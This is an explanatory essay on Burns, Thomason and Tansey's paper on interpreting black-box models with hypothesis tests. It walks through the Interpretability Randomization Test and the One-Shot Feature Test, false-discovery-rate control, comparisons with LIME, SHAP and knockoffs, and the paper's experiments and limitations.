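# "Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing" by Collin Burns, Jesse Thomason and Wesley Tansey

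## The problem and the paper's definition of an important feature

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, a machine-learning paper by Collin Burns, Jesse Thomason and Wesley Tansey, appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in conference proceedings in 2020. It concerns black-box models, which are trained models that a user can query for outputs without drawing on their inner workings. People who rely on such a model often want to know which features, or parts of an input, drove a particular prediction. A feature can be a gene's activity level, a patch of pixels in a photograph or a word in a sentence. Burns, Thomason and Tansey run a statistical test for each feature and try to limit the share of wrong answers among the features they report.

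Burns was at Columbia University at the time, Thomason at the University of Washington and Tansey at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Their preprint of March 2019 was titled *Interpreting Black Box Models with Statistical Guarantees*. They published the final version on pages 47–57 of the proceedings of the ACM-IMS Foundations of Data Science Conference (FODS '20), which the Association for Computing Machinery and the Institute of Mathematical Statistics held online on 19 and 20 October 2020. It was the first refereed conference in the series. Madigan (2020), one of its two chairs, reported that the programme committee accepted 17 of 57 submissions. ACM's *Program* lists the paper in a session on fairness, privacy and interpretability.

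### A list of genes

The motivating example is an oncologist with a black-box model that recommends a treatment based on the activity levels of genes in a patient's tumour. Before acting on the recommendation, the oncologist uses an interpretability method to list the genes that influenced it. If some of the listed genes had no real influence, the oncologist may accept or reject the treatment for a bad reason. A biologist who treats the list as findings about the disease may spend months studying a gene that the model never relied on.

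This kind of error is likely with genes because the activity levels of genes in the same biological pathway tend to rise and fall together. If a gene that the model doesn't use is correlated with one that it does, the unused gene will also be correlated with the model's output, and a method that relies on such correlations will list both as important.

### What LIME and SHAP leave open

LIME and SHAP dominated the field when Burns and colleagues wrote. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random parts removed, records the model's output on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the features' scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which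 is based on the Shapley value from game theory. If the features are revealed one at a time, the expected output can change with each one. A feature's score is the change when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

Correlation can give such a score to a feature the model ignores, as a toy case shows. Two genes have activity levels $a$ and $b$, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with a correlation of 0.9. The model's output is $a$, so it ignores $b$. For a patient with $a = b = 2$, revealing $b$ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1.8, because a high $b$ suggests a high $a$. Revealing $b$ second changes nothing. The average over the two orders is 0.9, so the gene the model ignores scores 0.9 and the gene that determines the output scores 1.1. The 0.9 is correct as a measure of information about the output, but it is a false positive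 for an oncologist who wants to know which genes the model used.

Lundberg and Lee also describe a common shortcut that fills in the unrevealed features as if the features were independent. In the toy case, the shortcut correctly gives $b$ a score of zero. But it also queries the model on patients with a high $a$ and a low $b$. The training data contains hardly any such patients, so a real model's output on them may be arbitrary.

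Burns and colleagues have three complaints about methods of this sort. The most basic is that the scores come with no control over errors. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, later illustrated this with a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. The scores don't give a clinician a cut-off for deciding which features to report. Reporting only weight would probably leave something out, while reporting every feature with a positive score would teach the clinician nothing about the model.

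The second complaint is that users therefore tend to tune by eye. LIME's users can choose how many features to list, how quickly the weight of an altered copy of the input falls with its distance from the original, and how to "remove" part of the input. Someone who adjusts these settings until the explanation looks sensible will end up with explanations that agree with what they already believed.

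The third complaint is the winner's curse. Scores that rest on random samples contain noise, so picking the highest of many scores tends to select features whose noise happened to be positive. Suppose 1,000 features have no effect and each score is standard normal noise. The top score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero on average, which would look like a strong finding on its own.

The older methods are still useful for finding faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier meant to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier had 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. A developer can check such a lead against the training data in minutes, so a few false leads waste little time. An error rate is worth having for readers who, like the oncologist,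 have no such quick check.

### Null hypotheses and false discoveries

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the default claim that there is nothing of interest to find. Here the null hypothesis for a feature is that it had no important effect on the prediction. The test computes a p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A small p-value justifies rejecting the null hypothesis and reporting the feature as important.

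Testing many features separately can produce many false positives. Suppose a tumour profile covers 1,000 genes, of which 50 matter to the prediction, and an analyst tests each gene and reports every p-value below 0.05. Suppose also that the test's power, or true positive rate, is 80%, meaning that it finds 80% of the genes that matter. The list will then contain 40 of the 50 important genes and about 48 of the 950 unimportant ones, since each unimportant gene has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. More than half of the reported genes are therefore unimportant, even though each test works as intended.

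A well-known case of this comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis without correcting for the number of brain locations tested. The analysis returned locations that "predicted" the emotional content of the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, describes this study and is named after it. It also collects reports of interpretability methods that give plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

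The quantity that Burns and colleagues set out to control is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the features reported as important. If $R$ is the number of features on the list and $V$ the number of those that do not belong there,

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right],$$

where the maximum only serves to make the share zero when the list is empty. In the gene example the FDR is about 54%. A procedure that holds it at 10% has to demand smaller p-values and will usually miss more of the 50 important genes in exchange. The promise is also one about averages. Any particular patient's list may contain two false genes in ten, or none.

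### The definition

Counting false positives requires a definition that settles which features are important. The paper defines importance by comparing the model's output on the real input with its output on inputs where the feature is replaced with something else.

Let $x$ be the input, say one patient's profile, and let $f$ be the model. Let $S$ be the feature or group of features under test, with values $x_S$, and write $x_{-S}$ for the values of everything else. A counterfactual distribution $Q$ supplies substitutes for $x_S$, given the rest of the input. Drawing a substitute $\tilde{x}_S$ from it and leaving the rest alone gives a counterfactual input

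$$\tilde{x} = (\tilde{x}_S,\, x_{-S}), \qquad \tilde{x}_S \sim Q(X_S \mid X_{-S} = x_{-S}).$$

The last ingredient is a test statistic $T$, which reduces the model's output to a single number. For a classifier it could be the probability that the model assigns to its top class. With capital letters for random quantities, the null hypothesis for $S$ is

$$H_0:\; T(f(X)) \preceq T(f(\tilde{X})).$$

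The sign $\preceq$ denotes stochastic ordering, which means that for every threshold $t$, the statistic on the original input is no more likely to exceed $t$ than the statistic on the counterfactual input. The group $S$ is important when this fails, meaning that the statistic is more likely to exceed some threshold with the original values than with the substitutes. Suppose a model gives a treatment an 82% chance of success. If plausible substitutes for one gene repeatedly lower that figure to around 40%, there is good evidence against the null hypothesis for that gene. If the figure stays between 80% and 84%, with the original in the middle of the range, there is no evidence against it.

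In practice Burns and colleagues test the simpler hypothesis that the two distributions are equal,

$$H_0:\; T(f(X)) \stackrel{d}{=} T(f(\tilde{X})).$$

The switch makes little difference for a one-sided test, which rejects only when the original statistic is unusually high. Equality is the borderline case of the ordering. If the original statistic tends to be lower than the counterfactual one, high values are even rarer than under equality, and so are false rejections. The paper offers two tests of the hypothesis, the slower Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) and the faster One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT).

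The definition handles the toy case above well. A model that ignores $b$ gives the same output whatever value replaces $b$, so $b$ is unimportant however closely it follows $a$. The definition has more trouble with redundant features because, as Teneggi and colleagues note, the IRT always holds every feature outside the tested group at its observed value. If either of two genes is enough to trigger the recommendation and both are highly active, replacing one leaves the other in place, so the output does not change and neither gene counts as important. Testing the two as a group would detect their importance, which is one reason to let $S$ contain more than one feature.

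### Why ordinary independence tests do not serve

Statisticians already had tests of feature importance, including one that Tansey had worked on. In *The Holdout Randomization Test for Feature Selection in Black Box Models*, Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used a predictive model to test conditional independence. In such a test, a feature is unimportant if it adds no information about the response once all the other features are known. This makes sense for a response measured in the world, such as a patient's survival time, which may have nothing to do with most genes.

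Testing for conditional independence doesn't identify the important features when the response is the model's own output. In a densely connected neural network, every input feeds into every unit of the next layer, so changing any input changes the output, if only slightly. The null hypothesis of conditional independence is therefore false for every feature, unless the feature's influence cancels exactly or the other features already determine its value, and a test with enough data would correctly reject it. The paper's definition compares distributions instead, so a feature can change the output slightly and still be unimportant.

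### What to put in the feature's place

The definition depends on the choice of $Q$. One requirement Burns and colleagues set is that the counterfactual inputs should look like real data. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, doesn't meet this requirement when it removes a patch of an image by greying it out, because the resulting photograph is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If the model's output changes, the cause could be either the missing information or the unfamiliar grey patch, and we can't tell which from the output.

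Choosing the true conditional distribution of the data, $P(X_S \mid X_{-S} = x_{-S})$, as $Q$ would make the test worthless, even though its samples look the most like real data. This is an inference from the equality version of the null hypothesis, and it depends on what is treated as random. Teneggi and colleagues observe that when all of $x$ is held fixed, the original output is a point mass at $f(x)$. Equality would then require every substitute to leave the statistic exactly unchanged, which would hardly ever happen in a dense network, so the null hypothesis would almost always be false, the same problem that arises with conditional independence.

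The hypothesis becomes more useful if one fixes only the rest of the input, $x_{-S}$, and treats $x_S$ as one draw from the process that generates the data. Then $X_S$ follows $P$ on the left side of the equation, and $\tilde{X}_S$ follows $Q$ on the right. If $Q = P$, the original and counterfactual inputs have the same distribution, and so do the results of applying $f$ and $T$ to them. The null hypothesis is then true for every feature and every model, even a model that multiplies one gene by a hundred and ignores the others. No feature would be important, and every discovery would be false.

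Tansey and colleagues can draw from the true conditional distribution because they leave the measured response unchanged. If a gene carries information about survival, replacing its value with a fresh draw makes the model worse at predicting the recorded survival time. Burns and colleagues have no measured response to compare with and recompute the model's output for each counterfactual, so any contrast has to come from $Q$ differing from the true conditional distribution.

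$Q$ therefore has to be deliberately uninformative, producing plausible values without the signal that the real value may carry. In their simulations, Burns and colleagues set $Q$ to the background distribution, which features follow when they carry no signal. The null hypothesis can then hold either because the model's output does not respond to the feature, or because it does respond but the feature's value is itself an ordinary draw from the background. A gene that the model weights heavily can thus be unimportant for a patient in whom its activity is normal. That seems right if the goal is to explain this patient's prediction and not the model in general.

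The requirements that substitutes be plausible and uninformative can conflict, most strongly when features are correlated. For the earlier patient with $a = b = 2$, realistic values of $a$ given $b = 2$ cluster around 1.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The observed 2 is therefore typical, and a test that draws substitutes from this conditional distribution will probably miss $a$, the only gene the model uses. If the substitutes came from the overall distribution of $a$, centred on 0, the observed value would stand out by two standard deviations. But $a = 0$ is more than four standard deviations below the value expected when $b = 2$, so almost no such patient exists. Replacing both genes together avoids the conflict, but then the test no longer shows which of the two the model used.

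There is also more than one reasonable background. For a tumour, it could be healthy tissue or other tumours of the same type. For the same patient and the same model, a gene that is overactive in nearly all tumours of that type may count as important against healthy tissue but unimportant against the other tumours, and both results can be correct.

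## The two tests and what they guarantee

For each feature, the IRT compares the original input with many counterfactual inputs and computes a p-value. The OSFT makes one comparison per feature, then uses the differences across all features to decide how large a difference must be for a feature to count as important.

### The Interpretability Randomization Test

For each feature, the IRT draws $K$ substitutes from $Q$ and queries the model on the $K$ counterfactual inputs. Let $t$ be the statistic on the original input and $\tilde t^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde t^{(K)}$ the statistics on the counterfactual ones. The p-value is

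$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde t^{(k)} \ge t\}}{K + 1}.$$

With $K = 99$, a feature whose original statistic is higher than all 99 others gets a p-value of 0.01. If nine of the 99 are at least as high as the original, the p-value is 0.10. If the model ignores the feature, all 99 tie with the original, and since ties count as at least as high, the p-value is 1.

This p-value is valid because, if the null hypothesis is true and the rest of the input is held fixed, the original statistic is one of 100 independent draws from the same distribution and is equally likely to have any rank among them. It has a 1% chance of being the highest and a 10% chance of being in the top ten, which are the p-values the formula gives for ranking first and tenth. The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator to count the original as one of the draws. Otherwise, a feature whose statistic was higher than those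 of all 99 substitutes would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

The same formula appears in the conditional randomization test of *Panning for Gold* (2016), a statistics paper about finding the variables that carry information about a measured response. Computing each statistic in that test may require fitting a new regression, whereas the IRT only queries an already trained model.

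The p-values then go through a correction for the number of features. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced the procedure that Burns and colleagues use. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with the cut-off $i\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the target FDR. It then finds the largest $i$ whose p-value is at or below its cut-off, and selects that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value. Here is the calculation for five features with $K = 99$ and a target of 0.2:

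| Rank | Draws at least as high as the original | p-value | Cut-off | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.08 | yes |
| 3 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.12 | yes |
| 4 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.16 | no |
| 5 | 59 | 0.60 | 0.20 | no |

The procedure can select a feature even if its p-value misses its own cut-off. If the second p-value were 0.09 instead of 0.03, the procedure would still select that feature, because the third p-value meets its cut-off.

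The cut-offs come from an estimate of the share of reported features that are false positives. If an analyst reports every feature with a p-value of at most 0.12, the five tests will produce at most $5 \times 0.12 = 0.6$ false positives on average. Three features pass, so the estimated share is $0.6/3 = 0.2$, which equals the target. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure selects as many features as possible while keeping this estimate at or below the target.

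They illustrated the gain with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Nine of the p-values were below 0.05. The older Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive, kept three of them at a level of 0.05. The new procedure kept four at an FDR of 0.05, and the fourth was the reduction in deaths.

### The price of a small p-value

The smallest p-value the IRT can produce is $1/(K+1)$, which may not be small enough. With 100 features and a target of 0.2, the first cut-off is $0.2/100 = 0.002$. If only one feature matters, the IRT needs at least 499 draws per feature to report it, because $1/(K+1)$ must be at most 0.002. Explaining a single prediction then requires generating 49,900 counterfactual inputs across the 100 features and running the model on each.

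Fewer draws are needed when more features matter, because the cut-off rises with each feature that passes. If ten of the 100 features beat all of their substitutes, the tenth cut-off is 0.02 and 49 draws per feature are enough. Burns and colleagues used $K = 100$ in their experiments, which makes the smallest possible p-value about 0.0099. With that many draws and a target of 0.2, features can be reported only if they make up at least about 5% of those tested.

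Li and Candès (2021), in *Deploying the Conditional Randomization Test in High Multiplicity Problems*, later addressed the same computational burden in the conditional randomization test. Their selection rule compares each p-value only with a fixed level, so nine draws per feature can be enough if the level is 0.1. But the analyst has to supply an ordering that puts the promising features first, and the FDR guarantee requires that ordering to be independent of the p-values.

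### The One-Shot Feature Test

The OSFT makes do with one draw. A p-value from one draw could only be 1/2 or 1, so the OSFT keeps the size of the difference instead. For feature $i$, with counterfactual input $\tilde x^{(i)}$, it computes

$$z_i = T(f(x)) - T(f(\tilde x^{(i)})).$$

A large positive $z_i$ means that the statistic fell sharply when the feature was replaced. The cause could be a real effect or an unlucky draw of the substitute. The negative differences indicate roughly how often it is an unlucky draw.

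If a feature is unimportant, the original and counterfactual statistics are two independent draws from the same distribution once the rest of the input is fixed. Swapping them flips the sign of $z_i$, so differences of $+3$ and $-3$ are equally likely. If three features have differences of $-2$ or below, a reasonable guess is that about three unimportant features have differences of $+2$ or above. This guess is conservative, since important features may also have negative differences by chance and inflate the count.

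Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, turned this idea into a selection rule, the knockoff filter. They worked with linear regression and gave each real variable a synthetic "knockoff" to compete against. *Panning for Gold* extended the method to model-X knockoffs, which need no assumption about how the response depends on the variables but do require their joint distribution. Theorem 1 of Burns and colleagues applies the rule to the OSFT's differences, with the threshold

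$$t^* = \min\left\{t > 0 : \frac{1 + \#\{i : z_i \le -t\}}{\#\{i : z_i \ge t\}} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

The search for $t$ runs over the sizes of the observed differences, and the OSFT selects every feature with $z_i \ge t^*$. If no $t$ meets the condition, it selects nothing. (Line 8 of the paper's Algorithm 2 prints the sign in this condition differently, so anyone implementing the test should follow Theorem 1.)

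Suppose ten features have differences of 5.1, 4.0, 3.2, 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.4, −0.3, −0.6 and −1.8, and the target is again 0.2. Some of the thresholds to check are:

| Threshold $t$ | Differences of $t$ or more | Differences of $-t$ or less | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 | 2 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |
| 1.8 | 5 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 2.1 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 2.7 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

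Only a threshold of 2.1 meets the target, so the OSFT selects the top five features. If the lowest score were −2.5 instead of −1.8, no threshold would meet the target and the OSFT would select no features.

The 1 in the numerator matters most when there are few discoveries. Suppose that no feature is important. The difference with the largest absolute value is still positive half the time. Without the 1, the rule would then estimate a false share of $0/1$ and report at least that feature, so at least half the time it would report only false positives.

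The 1 also sets a minimum number of candidates. At a target of 0.2, a discovery requires at least five, because with fewer the estimate is at least 1/4 even if no differences are negative. At a target of 0.1, the minimum is ten. Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022), in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, call this the threshold phenomenon. In their simulation of 1,000 drug comparisons, ten of which had a real effect, the knockoff filter found far more of the effects than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a target of 0.2, but broke down at smaller targets. Their remedy applies a fallback test to every variable that the filter leaves out, so that it can still be selected, but this requires more computation. They developed it for problems with a measured response.

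For the OSFT, the simpler remedy is to pool the differences from many inputs and choose one threshold for all of them. A single prediction may depend on only two or three features, but a few hundred predictions together provide many candidates. However, the error rate then applies to the pooled list as a whole, so a list for 300 patients can have an FDR of 20% even if most of the entries for one patient are false.

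The OSFT is faster than the IRT. With 100 features, it needs 100 counterfactual inputs, while the IRT may need 49,900. It also uses the size of an effect, whereas the IRT gives the same p-value to every feature that beats all its draws, regardless of the margin. But the OSFT draws only one substitute per feature, which makes its results noisy. If the substitute happens to resemble the original value, the test will miss an important feature. A second run on the same input may also produce a different list of features.

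### Effects in either direction

Both tests as described detect only features that raise the statistic. They would miss a gene that lowers a treatment's predicted chance of success, because replacing the gene raises the prediction and makes $z_i$ negative.

Taking the absolute value of $z_i$ wouldn't help the OSFT, since the rule needs negative scores to estimate the false positives. Burns and colleagues therefore draw a second counterfactual for the two-sided version. With $t$ for the original statistic and $\tilde t$ and $\tilde t'$ for the two counterfactual ones, a score with the required symmetry is

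$$|t - \tilde t'| - |\tilde t - \tilde t'|.$$

The extra draw $\tilde t'$ is a reference point, and the score is positive if the original prediction is further from it than the other counterfactual prediction is. If the original prediction is 0.30, the other counterfactual prediction is 0.80 and the extra draw is 0.76, the score is $0.46 - 0.04 = 0.42$. For an unimportant feature, $t$ and $\tilde t$ are interchangeable, so positive and negative scores are again equally likely.

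### When the guarantees hold

Each IRT p-value is valid if the substitutes come from the $Q$ in the null hypothesis. If they come from a generative model that only approximates $Q$, ordinary feature values may look unusual beside the substitutes, and unimportant features will then get small p-values too often.

FDR control requires more than valid p-values, because the correction also depends on how the p-values relate to one another. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a form of positive dependence. Under this condition, a higher test statistic for a true null hypothesis must never make high values of the other statistics less likely. One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet the condition if no statistic for a true null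 hypothesis is negatively correlated with any other.

A black-box model doesn't have to satisfy this condition. The two genes in the earlier toy case have activity levels $a$ and $b$ with a correlation of 0.9. If the model outputs $a + b$ and the substitutes come from the true conditional distribution, both null hypotheses hold. For a patient with $a = 2.5$ and $b = 2$, $a$ is 0.7 above the value that $b$ predicts, while $b$ is 0.25 below the value that $a$ predicts. Across patients these two deviations have a correlation of −0.9, so a small p-value for one gene tends to come with a large one for the other. The harm here is probably slight. Benjamini and Yekutieli report that for two negatively correlated normal statistics, the error rate only slightly exceeds the target at conventional levels.

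Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved that the procedure's guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests if the analyst divides the target by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. For the five features in the IRT example, this lowers the target from 0.2 to about 0.088 and the third cut-off from 0.12 to about 0.053, so the procedure selects two features instead of three. For 100 features, the number of draws needed to report a single feature rises from 499 to 2,593. Burns and colleagues kept the uncorrected procedure because it was sufficient in their experiments. The formal guarantee for their version therefore covers independent or positively dependent tests.

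Theorem 1 guarantees that the OSFT keeps the FDR at or below $\alpha$ under a stricter condition, that the differences $z_i$ are independent. Luo and colleagues state the underlying requirement for knockoffs in general: each unimportant feature's score must be equally likely to be positive or negative, given its size and all the other scores. Model-X knockoffs meet this requirement because the analyst constructs them jointly, so that exchanging any set of variables with their knockoffs leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The OSFT instead replaces one feature at a time and subtracts each result from the same original output. If that output is unusually high, many of the differences may be positive together.

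In an additive model the shared output cancels. If the statistic is a sum $g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_m(x_m)$, then replacing feature $i$ changes only one term, and

$$z_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(\tilde x_i).$$

When the features are independent of one another and the substitutes are drawn independently, the differences are independent too, and Theorem 1 applies. In a logistic regression, the log-odds are additive but the probability isn't, so the argument works only for the log-odds. The IRT gives the same p-values for the log-odds and the probability because it uses only the order of the outputs.

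Interactions between features can break the guarantee. Consider 20 features that are independent fair coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$, and a model that multiplies them together. Let $Q$ be a fresh coin flip. Whatever the other 19 values are, the output is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability both before and after the replacement, so every feature is unimportant by the paper's definition. But if the original output is $+1$, every difference is 0 or $+2$. About ten are $+2$ and none is negative, so the estimated false share is around 1/10 and the OSFT reports all ten. If the original output is $-1$, it reports nothing. The FDR is therefore almost 50% at a target of 20%.

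Pooling many inputs solves the problem in this example, because inputs with an output of $-1$ supply as many negative differences as the others supply positive ones. Burns and colleagues' general result for pooling, Corollary 1, is much weaker than Theorem 1, because with $N$ feature groups per input it bounds the FDR by $N\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$.

They state the corollary without a proof. A bound of $N\alpha$ is easy to derive if each of the $N$ groups gets its own threshold. The differences for one group come from separate inputs, so they are independent if the inputs are, and Theorem 1 then bounds the FDR of that group's list by $\alpha$. The false share of the merged list can't exceed the sum of the $N$ separate false shares, so its FDR is at most $N\alpha$. A single threshold for all the groups would need a further argument.

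For the 20 coin flips and a target of 0.2, the corollary's bound is 4, which is uninformative because an FDR can't exceed 1. To guarantee an FDR of at most 20% through the corollary, a user would have to run the OSFT at a target of 0.01, and the threshold rule would then report either no features or at least 100.

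## The experiments, their limits and other tests of feature importance

Burns and colleagues tried their tests on simulated data, photographs and film reviews. They could measure the false discovery rate only on the simulated data, where they knew which features were important.

### The synthetic benchmark

Burns and colleagues simulated one dataset with independent features and one with correlated features. They ran two models on each. One was a threshold model with 100 inputs, whose output changes only when an input crosses a threshold, and the other was a small neural network with 25 inputs. The target FDR was 0.2. They compared the IRT and the OSFT with six existing interpretability methods. Those methods have no built-in cut-off, so they were given a favourable one. If the new tests do better, a badly chosen cut-off for the existing methods is probably not the reason.

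With independent features and the neural network, the one-sided OSFT had a power of 0.962 and an FDR of 0.212, slightly above the target. The excess may be sampling noise, but it could also be real, since interactions in the network can break the independence that Theorem 1 requires.

The IRT failed in one setting, with correlated features and the threshold model. It selected no features there, so its FDR and power were both 0.000. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that both tests have high power relative to existing methods.

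Ties are a likely cause. If a feature and its substitute are on the same side of the threshold, the output doesn't change, and the tie counts against the feature. Suppose ten of the 100 substitutes tie with the original and the other 90 lower the output. The p-value is then 11/101, or about 0.11. With 100 features and a target of 0.2, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would select a feature with that p-value only if at least 55 features had p-values that low or lower. Ties affect the OSFT less because it draws only one substitute, which has a 90% chance of lowering the output.

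### Photographs

Burns and colleagues used the OSFT for real data because they considered the IRT not yet feasible at that scale. In the first study, they explained the predictions of Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on 50 ImageNet photographs. The features were patches of the image, and the substitutes came from an inpainting model, which fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings. The OSFT selected 72 of 222 patches drawn by hand (32%) and 50 of 169 patches from an automatic method (30%).

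Burns, Thomason and Tansey compare their method with LIME on a photograph of an impala. Inception v3 gave the impala class a probability of 0.904 on the original, 0.898 on one altered copy and 0.307 on another. Two methods that alter an image differently can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same prediction. One photograph that they chose themselves can't show which method is right more often.

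A photograph of an airship shows how the OSFT can go wrong. The inpainting model filled a patch of sky badly, the probability of the airship class fell from 0.970 to 0.811, and the OSFT selected the patch. The probability may have fallen because the classifier relied on the sky or because the fill was faulty. Burns and colleagues objected to the same ambiguity in LIME's grey patches.

They also checked whether the selection stays the same when the image is shifted by one pixel, a change a viewer would hardly notice. The mean overlap was 0.749, where 1 would be complete agreement. The classifier, the inpainting model and the selection threshold could each have contributed to the disagreement, and the overlap doesn't show how much each did.

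### Film reviews

The second study used BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from their context. BERT classified 1,000 film reviews and supplied the substitute words. At a target FDR of 0.15, the OSFT selected about 4% of the 95,518 words, or roughly four per review.

These selections are hard to interpret because BERT's substitutes approximate the true distribution of words in context. If $Q$ matched that distribution exactly, large positive and large negative differences would be about equally common, and the OSFT would be worthless because it would select next to nothing. It selected about 3,800 words, so the originals and the substitutes probably differ in some way that affects the classifier. Reviewers may choose more pointed words than BERT predicts, or BERT may sometimes produce a word that doesn't fit, like the badly filled patch of sky.

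The choice of test statistic can also produce false discoveries. If the statistic is the probability of whichever class the model chose for the original review, then with two classes it starts at 0.5 or more, so a substitute can lower it by up to 1 but raise it by at most 0.5. The OSFT then has no negative differences larger than 0.5 to count, and seven drops of more than 0.5 are enough for a selection at a target of 0.15, even if the originals and the substitutes come from the same distribution. Users can avoid this by fixing the class in advance, for example by always taking the probability that the review is positive, and using the two-sided version of the test.

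### Error rates without ground truth

Nobody knows which patches and words were truly important, so the FDR is unmeasured in both real-data studies. Corollary 1 bounds the FDR by the target multiplied by the number of feature groups per input, which guarantees nothing in either study. The 50 photographs contain 222 hand-drawn patches, so at least one photograph has five or more, and the bound is at least 1 at the benchmark's target of 0.2. The reviews average 96 words, which puts the bound above 14.

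Burns and colleagues report that the selected features intuitively explain the predictions. By their own standards this is weak evidence, since they criticize tuning by eye. It would be more informative to draw many substitutes for a random sample of the selected words and see how often the single draw had been unlucky. Others could still do this with the code for all three experiments, which Burns and colleagues released in a public repository, *interpretability hypothesis testing* (2019).

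Burns, Thomason and Tansey acknowledge that poor counterfactuals can mislead the test, and suggest filtering them out or inspecting them by eye. The airship patch would be easy to catch this way. Filtering is sound if it depends only on the quality of the substitute, because it then amounts to choosing a different $Q$. It is harder to defend if the user inspects only the selected features, or knows how the model responded to each one. Discarding discoveries that look odd would bring back the tuning by eye that the tests were supposed to replace.

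The user must also choose the feature groups. If a patch covers only part of an animal, the inpainting model may restore the missing part from the rest, and the patch will seem unimportant. If it covers the whole animal, the test can't show which part mattered. Burns, Thomason and Tansey acknowledge one other limitation, the amount of computation the tests need. Even the OSFT needs a suitable generative model for each kind of data.

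### Importance across many cases

In *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, Lee, Sood and Craven (2019) had already combined hypothesis tests with a way of choosing feature groups. They ask which features matter to a model's accuracy over a whole set of cases. Burns and colleagues do not cite this work.

Lee and colleagues alter a feature in every held-out case, either by erasing it or by shuffling its values between cases, and record the change in the model's loss, which measures its error against the true outcome. Their null hypothesis is that the median change is zero. They also test groups of features, which they choose by arranging the features in a tree. In medical records, for example, the group "diseases of the esophagus" contains 28 more specific diagnoses and subgroups. The procedure tests the broad group first, continues to its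 members only if the group matters, and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to each set of siblings. In their study of asthma attacks, the tree contained 8,740 hypotheses.

This procedure handles redundant features well. Erasing one of two redundant genes may change nothing, but erasing both will raise the loss, and the procedure reports the pair. Its FDR control assumes the p-values of siblings are independent, an assumption that may fail for related diagnoses. Erasure also has the same weakness as LIME's grey patches. The result describes the model's behaviour across patients, so an oncologist can't learn from it what drove the recommendation for one of them.

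Later work on model-wide importance has changed either the test or the substitutes. *AICO* (2025) masks a feature across the test set and tests the null hypothesis that the feature's median effect on performance is zero or negative. A randomised sign test gives exact p-values without retraining the model. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) substitutes values from a generative model instead of erasing the feature, so that the altered cases look realistic. Realistic substitutes can make the null hypothesis trivial in the film reviews, but not here, because performance is measured against recorded outcomes.

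Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, tests whether a feature is conditionally independent of the true outcome, which is a question about the data rather than a particular model. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, supplies both the predictions and the substitutes. On simulated data with two closely correlated features, the test wrongly rejected 10% of true null hypotheses at a nominal level of 5%. Salem suggests that imperfect substitutes caused the excess. They could cause false rejections in the IRT too, but this evidence is weak because the 10% comes from only 20 tests (four irrelevant features in five runs), with two errors where one would be expected.

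### Later tests of a single prediction

Two papers that cite Burns and colleagues also focus on individual predictions. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi and colleagues let the analyst choose which other features to hold at their observed values. The test compares the model's output with and without the tested feature's observed value, each time sampling the features that are not fixed from their distribution given those that are. The IRT is the special case in which all the other features are held fixed.

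The extra freedom helps with redundant genes, because letting one vary exposes the effect of the other. But it also lets correlations between features affect the result. In the earlier toy case, if the analyst holds no other feature fixed, setting $b = 2$ changes the distribution of the output because $b$ is correlated with $a$. The null hypothesis is then false for $b$, even though the model never uses it.

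Teneggi and colleagues also connect these tests to SHAP. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, they combine the tests for a feature over every possible choice of fixed features. With many draws, the expected p-value of the combined test is at most $2(1-\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the feature's Shapley value. This bound is seldom useful in practice. In their clinical example, the patient's weight has a Shapley value of 0.35, so the bound is 1.3, which is uninformative because a p-value can't exceed 1. A bound of 0.05 or less requires a Shapley value of at least 0.975.

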